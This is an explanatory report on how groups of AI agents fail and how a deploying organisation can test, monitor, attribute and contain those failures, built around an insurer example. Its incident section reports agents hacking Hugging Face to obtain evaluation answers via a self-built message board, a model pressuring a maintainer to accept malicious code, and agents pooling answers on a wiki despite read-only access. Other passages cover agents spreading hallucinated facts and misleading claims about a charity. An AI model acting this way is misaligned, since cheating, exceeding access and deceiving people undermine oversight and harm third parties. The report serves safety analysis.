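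Agents also stopped emailing colleagues that refused to take part or raised concerns, and carried on with the rest. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a request 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the team gives up only if all five refuse. The team then refuses 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, of requests, even though no agent has become less scrupulous or left its duty to another. Agents running on the same model would all refuse together more often than 1 per cent of the time, but the team would still refuse less often than a single agent.

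Researchers could test for diffusion of responsibility by giving an agent the same task and information each time and changing only whether it expects a reviewer to check its work. The study's transcripts can suggest causes but can't separate them this way. Its scores show that the gap existed for this model in these scenarios.

Shen and colleagues also report that simple review steps did not close the gap. The insurer should therefore do more than add a reviewer. It can repeat a constraint, such as a ban on judging claimants by their neighbourhood, in the instructions of every agent whose work could break it. It can also have software send a claim to a manager whenever any agent objects, so that the other agents can't continue without the one that objected.

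### A mailing list that never existed

Agents in a common environment may also keep adapting to one another until their shared facts, terms or conventions no longer match reality, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. Reid and colleagues call this shared-understanding drift.

The main example comes from the AI Village, where the research project AI Digest gives agents from several companies their own computers and memories and a shared group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, were organising an event for 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

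All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although several people told them that the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Reid and colleagues estimate that the recovery effort took more than eight hours of each agent's time.

Before Sonnet created the empty file, the only evidence for the list was o3's word. Afterwards, any agent that looked in the shared folder found a file with the right name, without needing a message. The agents also saved the false belief in their memories, which they reread at the start of later sessions. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* includes an organiser's message describing the same process with supposedly lost sign-ups. He thought that one agent had hallucinated the responses and that all the agents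 had then recorded this as fact.

A claim can look more certain after an agent condenses its memories. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich's account of the Village as an outside observer, explains that agents do this regularly, and that they often keep the conclusion but lose the doubts about it. In a later project, the agents offered a benefits eligibility tool to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

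A group of agents can drift into an unworkable plan without relying on a false fact. When the Village's agents discussed what they might ask human helpers to do, they first proposed a piece of art visible from space, then cut it down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had expanded the hunt into a worldwide network of buried time capsules with environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made some sense given the one before, but nobody could have carried out the whole plan.

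The invented mailing list began with a fault in one agent, and AI Digest says that o3 hallucinated more than the others. But the group kept repeating the invention after people had corrected it. Kozobarich points out that the Village is not a controlled experiment. Nobody ran the four agents separately on the same job, so the case can't show whether a single agent with a long memory would have been just as hard to correct.

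### Checking shared beliefs against outside sources

To prevent drift, Reid and colleagues recommend external re-grounding, which means regularly checking what the agents rely on against a source outside the group. Suppose the instances of the insurer's assessment agent share a file of notes. One instance writes that the policy covers spoiled food up to 300 dollars, when the real limit is 200, and the others start to apply the higher figure.

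A re-grounding program would compare each note with the matching clause in the policy. It would replace the wrong figure, including any copies in the agents' memories, and set aside notes for which it found no source. It would also list the claims that agents had decided using the wrong figure. The agents must not be able to edit the policy document, or their mistake could spread to it.

Replacing the false entry matters more than announcing the correction. In the AI Village, people corrected the agents by sending messages, but a file and several memories still supported the list. In another incident there, agents searched for a document they had hallucinated and treated a person's correction as gaslighting because their logs recorded the search. A sole deployer can remove the conflicting records itself by deleting the file and editing the memories.

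The best interval between checks depends on how quickly a false note does damage. If a false note affects 40 claims a day and is equally likely to appear at any time, it affects an average of 140 claims before a weekly check finds it, or 20 before a daily check does. Re-grounding also requires an outside record to check against. No outside record defines what the insurer means by an "urgent" claim, so Reid and colleagues recommend fixing the meaning of such terms in the agents' instructions.

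### Incidents outside the laboratory

In recent incidents, groups of agents have affected people who had no part in deploying them. In the first of three that Anderson reviews, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's researchers revealed in August 2026 that the agents had coordinated through a message board they had made themselves. In its reasoning, one agent cited the other agents' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

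The second incident occurred while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. Instances in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories, and the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The third was a deliberate attack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage, dividing the work into parts that looked harmless to the agents that received them.

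In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) reports a later, less damaging case in which researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the wiki to pool answers to a task, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet.

In the Hugging Face attack, one organisation ran all the agents and could have stopped any of them, but it had not intended them to form a group. A diagram of the links it had built would have shown separate agents. A deployer therefore has to consider both the channels it has given its agents and every other place where they can leave something for one another to find.

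It is harder to establish whether the group made its members behave worse. Anderson suggests that in the Hugging Face case, contact with the others may have made each agent more misaligned, or the swarm, viewed as a single agent, may have been less aligned than its members. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models that refused fewer hacking tasks. The company believes that training its models to work as subagents helped make them defer to other agents, which would mean that part of the cause was in the models themselves.

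### Does the structure matter more than the models?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that a group's structure determines its safety more than its models do. They use "interaction topology" to mean which agents see one another's work, in what order, and how the system combines their answers.

In one study, four agents judged 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents ran on the same model but played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each saw the opinions of those before it, and the last one decided. Only the order of the agents changed. With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the approval rate ranged from 36.4 to 95.4 per cent. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 71.5 to 93.2 per cent, so the order alone could change the number of approvals by more than 200 per 1,000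 applicants.

In another arrangement, the four agents judged separately and a fifth combined their opinions. This removed the effect of order, but the small model then approved 98.3 per cent of applications, including about 95 per cent of those with low credit scores, so it treated demographic groups almost equally because it barely assessed risk.

In response to the suggestion that better-aligned agents would solve the problem, Bajaj and colleagues point out that the agents were identical in every order. This is a good argument that order mattered for these models, but the experiment didn't vary alignment, so it doesn't show that order would matter as much for better-aligned ones.

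The paper is less convincing when it argues that larger models make the problem worse because they agreed with one another more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost no errors. In its own results, the range of approval rates fell from 59 points to 21.7 with the larger Llama model, and that model still distinguished good credit from bad when the agents judged separately. (These ranges come from the appendix; the main text gives smaller ones.) Changing the order also changed which agent made the final decision, so the effect may not come entirely from which agent spoke first.

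The opposing view is that most group failures are single-agent faults that the group amplifies. Reid and colleagues treat the reliability of single agents as central to how often errors cascade, partly because Barrak found that a flawed first plan best predicted failure. If they are right, a better model should fix most of the problem without any change to the group's structure.

Shen and colleagues come closest to testing both views, because they changed both the structure and the model on the same tasks. They varied size, hierarchy and connections across 90 consultancies, which made little difference to the results. They also replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how far teams fell below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

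| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Switching to Opus 4.5 almost closed the first two gaps, which suggests that much depends on the model and not only on structure. The third gap remained because single agents and teams improved by the same amount, even though Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation when it worked alone. This suggests that group failures are not just single-agent faults made larger. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, but partly because its single agents also scored low on ethics.

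The evidence therefore suggests that the effect of a structure depends on both the model and the task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) also reports that communication patterns affect some models strongly but well-aligned ones hardly at all. For the insurer, a vendor's update could create or remove a group failure even if the four agents keep the same jobs and links. Adding a fifth agent could do so even if the model stays the same, so either change is a reason to test the whole system again.

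## Testing, monitoring and tracing the assembled system

A test of the whole system can find failures that tests of its parts miss. Suppose the insurer checks that the intake agent copies every date exactly as the customer wrote it, and tests the assessment agent on sample records with dates such as 2026-07-03. Both agents pass. When the insurer connects them, the intake agent sends "03/07/2026" and the assessment agent reads it as 7 March instead of 3 July. Each agent still does what its own test required, but the tests were based on different date formats.

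Other failures appear only after agents have worked together for a while, such as the jam at the bank or a false note in a shared file. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend configuring all the agents as the organisation will deploy them and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment.

### Four stages of testing

Reid and colleagues (2025) describe four stages, with a failure able to do more harm at each one. The first is simulation, in which the real agents act in an artificial environment. The insurer could write a program that plays the customers and the bank, simulate a storm, and add payment agents until the bank's queue starts to grow. The second is a sandbox, with realistic data and software but no outside connection. There the insurer could rerun last year's storm claims, for which it knows the right decisions. The third is a pilot, in which the system handles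 a few real claims, perhaps from one town, under closer human supervision. In the fourth, the insurer releases the system fully and keeps monitoring it.

A simulation can show that a failure is possible and what conditions cause it, but it gives only a rough idea of how often it will happen in real use. For example, the simulated customers may fill in forms more clearly than real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the organisation trusts its simulation. If 4 of 1,000 simulated claims fail and the insurer chooses a factor of 3, it should plan for a failure rate of 1.2 per cent. They offer no rule for choosing the factor, so the result is a cautious planning figure rather than a measurement.

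The method also doesn't work when no claim fails, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. A thousand claims without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, so the insurer would do better to multiply that figure.

The same starting point can lead to different results, so the insurer has to repeat each test, and ruling out rare failures takes many runs. To be fairly confident that a failure affects fewer than one claim in 10,000, it would need to test about 30,000 claims without seeing that failure. Group failures are even harder to rule out, since a simulated storm with 5,000 payments tests only once whether the bank jams.

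The insurer also cannot test every situation. If each agent can be in ten relevantly different conditions, four agents have 10,000 combinations and five have 100,000, not counting the different orders in which messages could arrive.

Agents also adapt to one another and accumulate memories, so a two-hour test with empty memories is weak evidence of how the system will behave in its sixth week. The insurer could start some tests with the files and memories from a long run. Reid and colleagues say that small changes to a prompt or a set of tools can effectively create a different agent. They suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the group behaves differently.

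A pilot has real customers, but its closer supervision can hide problems. If a clerk notices doubtful dates during the pilot and phones the customers, the results will look good until the clerk moves to other work. The insurer should count each call as a failure the clerk caught, and reduce the supervision in steps.

Some systems never reach a pilot. Reid and colleagues (2026) report that risk assessors often refuse to approve agents whose possible actions nobody can list. The usual solution is to restrict the agents until an ordinary risk assessment can cover them. This is feasible for an agent handling small insurance claims but would rule out a general-purpose digital worker.

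### Fault injection

Some faults are too rare or dangerous to wait for, so engineers introduce them deliberately and observe the effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes this technique, fault injection, as a standard way to test a system's resilience. Fault injection on live systems is called chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix's Simian Army.

Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults wherever information crosses a boundary, including handoffs, memory, tools and outside services. For the insurer, the tests might look like this:

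| Place | Injected fault | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The incident date moves by a week | The claim stops before payment |
| Memory | A shared note gives a limit of 300 dollars instead of 200 | A comparison with the policy removes the note |
| Tool | The bank pays, but its confirmation gets lost | The agent does not pay again |
| Agent | The assessment agent stops halfway through a claim | Another instance finishes the claim |
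| Outside service | The policy database takes a minute to answer | Claims wait, and the agents send no extra requests |

The insurer should measure how many faults the system detects before they affect anything outside it, how long detection takes, how many other records each fault spreads to, and whether the system recovers without help. These measures show whether the system contained a false note, because a program caught it after the first claim, or amplified it into 40 wrong decisions.

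Tests that use only obvious faults, such as outages, will make a system look better than it is. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five configurations of single agents on twelve kinds of fault, with ten tests of each. Depending on the fault, the configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 of the ten tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data. A likely reason is that a wrong figure is harder to notice than an error message, because it looks like any other figure.

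Testers also need to separate the effects of an injected fault from other problems in the same run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can, for example, delay a handoff and mark the delay in the handoff's ordinary record. An investigator can then trace the consequences from that point.

### Monitoring after release

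Monitoring requires a record of what is normal. The insurer could track the number of messages per claim, the share of claims that go back to intake for missing information, and the share that it pays. It should look into unexpected changes in either direction, including those that look like improvements. For example, if 4 per cent of claims usually go back to intake and the figure drops to 1 per cent after a vendor's update, the intake agent may have started guessing missing dates.

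A model used as a judge can read far more of the agents' messages than a person can, but it may share the agents' blind spots. Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend checking the judge against human readers and repeating the check after any meaningful change to the judge or the system.

The insurer's own mistakes are also valuable test material, because few others are available. Public databases mostly contain dramatic failures, and organisations tend not to disclose subtler ones.

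### How much people can review

Human review has limited capacity, like any other part of the system. Fifty agents that each take 12 consequential actions an hour produce 600 an hour. At two minutes per action, reviewing them all would take 20 people working without a break. If software sends only the riskiest 5 per cent to people, one person can review the resulting 30 actions, but only by working the full hour. A reviewer who spends 45 minutes of each hour reviewing would get through 22 of the 30.

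The other 570 actions then depend on the software's limits and automatic checks, and on how well it assesses risk. Suppose 1 per cent of all actions, or six an hour, are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they see.

| Actions reviewed | Reviewers | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Riskiest 5%, containing half the errors | 1 | 3.6 |
| Riskiest 5%, containing 5% of the errors | 1 | 5.8 |

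The last row could describe an insurer that ranks claims by size alone. That may be sensible, since a large mistake costs more than a small one, but the misread date would never reach a reviewer. It was in an ordinary claim for 450 dollars, and none of the agents had expressed doubt about it. Reid and colleagues advise sending actions to human reviewers if they are irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain, as well as if they have a high impact.

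The reviewer should also see some of the actions that the software rates as safe. For example, one person could review the 24 riskiest actions each hour and six chosen at random from the rest. The 240 random checks in a 40-hour week would find only about one error, so estimating the normal error rate would take months. The checks would reveal a serious deterioration much sooner. If an update made 10 per cent of these lower-risk actions wrong, the reviewer would find an error about every two hours.

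Reviewers also become less careful. Reid and colleagues describe automation bias, in which reviewers trust the system's output too much and stop forming their own view, and decision fatigue, in which repeated requests lead them to approve without thinking. If the 20 people who review everything catch only 40 per cent of errors, they miss 3.6 an hour, the same number as one alert reviewer who checks 30 well-chosen actions.

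Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long items have been queued, how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they overrule the agents. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing the agents sacrifices some of their speed, but overloaded reviewers stop checking the agents' work.

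### Planted errors

An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some among the actions they review. If the insurer plants 50 wrong claims and the reviewers catch 30, their detection rate is 60 per cent, with a plausible range of about 45 to 75. The software must cancel any planted claim that a reviewer approves. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving old cases to people who have plenty of time, then comparing what they find with what reviewers catch under the normal load. If the people with more time catch 90 per cent of errors and the reviewers catch 60, the reviewers probably know what to look for but are too rushed.

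Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a set of failed agent runs that included both kinds. A simple program that looked only at the words in each turn, without comparing turns, located 66 per cent of the planted errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones. The two groups also came from different kinds of task, which explains part of the gap. Still, the insurer would do better to plant copies of mistakes its agents have made, although these test only for known kinds of mistake.

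### What an execution log must hold

After a failure, someone has to establish which agent and which step caused it. This is called causal attribution, and it depends on what the log records. Many logs record only what each agent wrote. For the misread date, such a log might contain "incident date 7 March" and "claim approved", but not whether the assessment agent had seen the customer's form.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three systems with much fuller logs. For the run as a whole, each log records the task, the system's design, and the agents' prompts and tools. For each step, it records:

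- the step's number and the agent that acted
- everything the agent received as input
- what the agent wrote
- each tool call, with its arguments, result and status.

The insurer should add to its logs the instance's identifier and the version of every file the agent read. Reid and colleagues would also log how the receiving agent interpreted a message. An entry such as "03/07/2026, read as 7 March" would immediately show how the agent had read an ambiguous date.

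Chen and colleagues tested the value of the extra records by having a model look for the decisive step with and without them. With full logs, the model found the right step in 30 per cent of cases and the right agent in 66 per cent, compared with 17 and 54 per cent when it saw only the agents' outputs. Removing just the inputs lowered the success rate for steps from 30 to 19 per cent, so an organisation that can't store everything should keep the inputs. The insurer's log will therefore hold customers' bank details and need the same protection as the claims.

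### Why attribution can fail

Reid and colleagues write that attribution can fail because records are missing, because the decisive step is hard to identify, or because there is no decisive step. Better logging solves the first problem and helps with the second.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues define a decisive error through a hypothetical correction. Let *τ* be the original run and *Z* its outcome, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps adjust. Call the result *τ*′. The mistake is decisive if

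*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes satisfy this, the earliest counts. For the storm claim, that is the intake agent's misreading of the date.

Chen and colleagues would sometimes blame a different agent. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, they blame that agent. Given the same log, they would blame the assessment agent if the insurer had told it to compare every date with the form. The insurer may want both answers, because the first definition helps it prevent errors and the second helps it catch them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally that a failure can have several defensible explanations.

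The jam at the bank has no decisive step under the first definition, because correcting any one of the 60 payment agents still leaves the bank with too many requests. The insurer would have to stop 20 agents to clear the jam. *DCFA* (2026) proposes choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, but all 60 agents are tied. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) can divide responsibility among interacting steps using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group. By symmetry, each payment agent would get one-sixtieth of the responsibility. This is fair, but it doesn't help the insurer, which needs to put the requests in a single queue.

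### How well models find the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test whether models can do this work. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches, files and calculations. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled, and their logs have up to ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

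Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before they discussed them. They judged what a correction would have done, but did not rerun the systems to check.

GPT-4o then searched the logs for the mistake in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Going step by step was best for finding the step where the mistake occurred, with 14.2 per cent.

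Accuracy has improved considerably since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that maps which steps used information from which others. It traces the failure backwards along these links, looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and selects up to four possible causes. A model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The GPT-4o figures are for tests in which the model was not given the right answer to the original question.

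| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

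The scores for the three newer models appear to come from about half of the benchmark, which includes only 28 long logs, so small differences between them and EMFA mean little. Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger or more capable models aren't consistently better at finding the right step. That seems too pessimistic, since no small model they prompted in the same way found it in more than 23 per cent of short logs or 11 per cent of long ones.

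Chen and colleagues found that at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from the outputs recorded in its logs, so even a perfect reader might not score 100 per cent. The insurer has full logs of its own system, so it might do better than the table suggests.

High scores on other benchmarks call for some caution. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by injecting an error into a successful run and kept only if the result changed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives firmer evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion, but the injection can leave traces. In one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 per cent. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, because the models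 had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stopped.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people make the final decision on attribution, because a wrong decision can change what happens next. This recommendation is based on the 2025 figures, but it still holds when the best methods choose the wrong step at least half the time on long logs. A model could instead suggest three steps for a person to examine, which should take less than 27 minutes.

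It is easier to identify the agent that causes the most failures overall than the agent responsible for a particular failure. In the Magentic-One logs, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. The insurer could use such totals to decide which agent to improve first, without relying on a method's answer for any single claim.

### Rerunning a failure

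*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. It recommends that investigators return to a saved state, change one thing and run the system again. The insurer could restore the storm claim to the moment before assessment, change 7 March to 3 July, and run the assessment 20 times with each date. If the agent approves the claim every time with the wrong date and rejects it every time with the right one, the wrong date caused the payment.

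So far the measured benefit of rerunning is small. When Chen and colleagues let a model test its hypotheses by rerunning the system, its accuracy in identifying the decisive step rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent.

A saved state can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment where tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

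The final results were the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Before relying on its saved states, the insurer should restore one, rerun it without changes and compare each step with the original run.

### Stopping the system and undoing its actions

Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool, cancel pending actions and switch to manual work. A reviewer who can only approve or reject individual actions can't do much about a faulty update that affects every action.

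Even a quick stop comes after some damage. At 600 actions an hour, or ten a minute, the agents will have taken 320 actions if a reviewer notices a fault after half an hour and needs two minutes to stop them and any subagents.

Manual work also requires staff who can still do it. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for them so that they keep their skills. But a few experienced clerks couldn't match the agents' pace, so the insurer should decide in advance which claims can wait.

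How much the insurer can undo depends on how far an action has gone. It can restore its own records and cancel a payment it is still holding, but it may not be able to recover money it has already paid out, and it can't take back leaked bank details.

A holding period helps only if it is longer than the time needed to detect a fault. If monitoring usually detects a bad update within 40 minutes, holding payments for an hour will stop most of the wrong ones. If only a daily audit would find the fault, a one-hour hold will delay honest customers and stop almost none of the wrong payments. Letters that contain personal data may need a longer hold than small payments.

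Rollback can also destroy evidence, because it replaces the failed state with an earlier one. The insurer should copy the failed state and its log before rolling back, or it may repair a claim without learning what went wrong.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause a new error. Suppose the payment agent pays 450 dollars at 10:05, and at 10:20 the insurer returns the agent to its state at 10:00. The agent's context no longer contains the payment, so it may pay the claim again. The insurer therefore has to check for earlier payments in the payment service's own list, which a rollback of the agent can't change.

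## Who bears the remaining risk, and where the organisation's reach ends

However well the insurer tests and monitors its agents, it will sometimes pay out money that no rollback can recover. The party that could have prevented a failure, the person who answers for it inside the organisation, and the party that pays for it are often different. Suppose the vendor updates its model and the intake agent starts to misread dates. The vendor could have avoided the fault, and the insurer could have caught it by testing the update. The head of claims may have to explain it to the board. The insurer bears the loss if it pays an invalid claim as a result, but a customer whose valid claim is rejected bears that loss instead.

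Losses to customers are easy to overlook. If the insurer wrongly rejects 100 claims and only 30 customers complain, the other 70 go without the money they are owed, and the insurer's accounts show a small profit.

### Who can prevent which failure

Besides the insurer and the model vendor, the parties may include a platform supplier, a company that sells the software the insurer uses to build and connect its agents. The table shows what each party could do about the main failures.

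| Failure | Deployer | Model vendor | Platform supplier | Outside parties | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread date passed along the chain | Check the date against the form | Improve the model's reading | Reject badly formatted fields | Customer can correct it, if asked | Insurer or customer |
| Agent borrows another's authority | Narrow the permissions | Train models to question requests | Set safe defaults | Very little | Insurer |
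| Same flaw in every agent | Use outside evidence | Correct the flaw | Offer several models | Shop can confirm a purchase | Insurer or customer |
| Jam at the bank | Put requests in one queue | Very little | Limit request rates | Bank can refuse requests | Customers who wait |
| Leak of personal data | Restrict what agents can read | Protect data on its servers | Keep customers' data apart | Very little | Customer |
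| Faulty model update | Test before switching | Give notice, keep the old version | Let users fix a version | Nothing | Insurer or customer |

The deployer can do something about every failure in the table, which is a good reason to make it answer to customers for all of them. But it often can't remove the cause, because only the vendor can retrain the model.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a "many-hands problem". The vendor knows more about the model's limitations, while the deployer knows which tools the agent has and what it does day to day, so neither has a full view of the risk. Gardhouse et al. warn that risk management suffers when responsibility falls on someone without practical control. A sole deployer has a milder version of the problem because it can see all the messages between its agents, but it still has to ask the vendor about faults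 in the model itself, such as why it began to misread dates.

### A named owner for each agent and for the system

The organisation should make someone within it accountable for each agent before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. They add that accountability can attach to roles fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake afterwards.

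Besides an owner for each agent, the insurer needs another person who owns the whole system, including its links, shared files and combined losses. When 60 payment agents overload the bank, each may be working exactly as its owner intended. Without someone responsible for the whole system, each owner may leave the problem to a colleague, much as agents in a team may leave ethics to one another.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published the most detailed advice on dividing up this work. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives example duties for four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for; product teams build, test and monitor them; security teams set protections and look for weaknesses; and users follow the rules and report faults. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework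 For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

One of IMDA's case studies covers a three-agent system that drafts reports at the accounting firm PwC Singapore. A use case owner remains accountable for the system's responsible use and confirms that it serves a proper purpose. A risk team advises on controls, a development team maintains the agents and handles model changes, and staff must check each draft before using it. This arrangement is close to what the insurer needs because one person is accountable for the whole application.

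IMDA is less strict about individual agents. It allows an agent's identity to be tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. But a supervising agent can't be held accountable as a person can, and the members of a department may each assume that someone else is watching. The insurer would do better to tie every agent, directly or through other agents, to a named person, and to reassign the agent when that person leaves.

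The owner also needs the power to act. If the head of claims answers for the intake agent but only the IT department can postpone a model update, the insurer is holding the head of claims responsible for a change they can't stop. Either the head of claims should be able to block the update, or IT should answer for it.

### Limits on loss

An owner can't sensibly accept a risk without knowing how large it could get. Limits on single payments or single agents can add up to far more than the insurer means to spend. If each of the 60 payment instances may pay out 10,000 dollars a day, together they could pay 600,000, whereas the insurer normally pays 60,000 a day (200 claims averaging 300 dollars).

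A limit of 90,000 dollars a day for the whole system would leave room for a busy day. If a fault raised every payment by half, the system would overpay by 30,000 dollars on a normal day and reach the limit only at the end of it. After a storm, honest claims might reach the limit by ten in the morning. Somebody would then have to raise it, and that decision should go to someone who isn't rewarded for paying claims quickly.

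Small losses can add up even when no single transaction looks alarming. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. Anthropic later improved the system and added a second agent as its "CEO", and results at its own offices got much better. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A limit on each purchase might have stopped the PlayStation, but only a limit on total losses would have stopped a long series of small ones.

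IMDA calls the risk that remains after all such measures residual risk, and says the organisation has to decide whether it can tolerate it. The insurer has to consider both predictable losses and rare, large ones. If it overpays 2 per cent of 50,000 claims a year by an average of 100 dollars, it loses 100,000 dollars a year, which it can build into its premiums. A fault that costs 90,000 dollars a day for three days might happen once in ten years. That averages only 27,000 dollars a year, but the insurer needs 270,000 dollars available when it happens. Neither figure includes losses to customers whose claims are wrongly rejected, so the system's owner should also limit how many doubtful rejections can go out without a person reading them.

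Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, made this kind of decision for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Agents handle about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposal. Agents don't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos has accepted that some password resets will go wrong, because it can reverse them.

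### Starting an action and approving it

Companies have long prevented one employee from both requesting and approving a large payment. Reid and colleagues recommend extending this separation of duties to agents. The insurer already has a version of it, since the assessment agent can only propose payments and the payment agent can only make them.

Dividing proposal and approval between two agents gives less protection than dividing them between two people, because an approver that uses the same model and reads the same record as the proposer will probably repeat the proposer's mistakes. This is a good reason to keep leaving payments above 500 dollars to a claims manager.

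The rule matters as much for the people who run the agents. If the manager who wants faster payments can also raise the 500-dollar limit, separating the agents gives very little protection. The insurer could let the claims department propose a new limit and require the finance department to approve it.

### Why an agent is not quite an employee

Much of this advice treats agents like staff. In a 2025 study, Reid and colleagues defend the comparison up to a point, because organisations already know how to give imperfect workers narrow roles, supervise them and keep records of what they did. But the comparison fails for sanctions. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, discussing the study, says there is no AI equivalent of "you're fired".

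Suppose a clerk could steal 1,000 dollars with a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, and would lose 50,000 dollars in earnings if dismissed. The expected penalty is 10,000 dollars, so even a fairly dishonest clerk has a reason not to steal. An agent has no earnings to lose. The insurer can end the instance that made a bad payment, but the next instance starts from the same specification with no memory of what happened to the last one.

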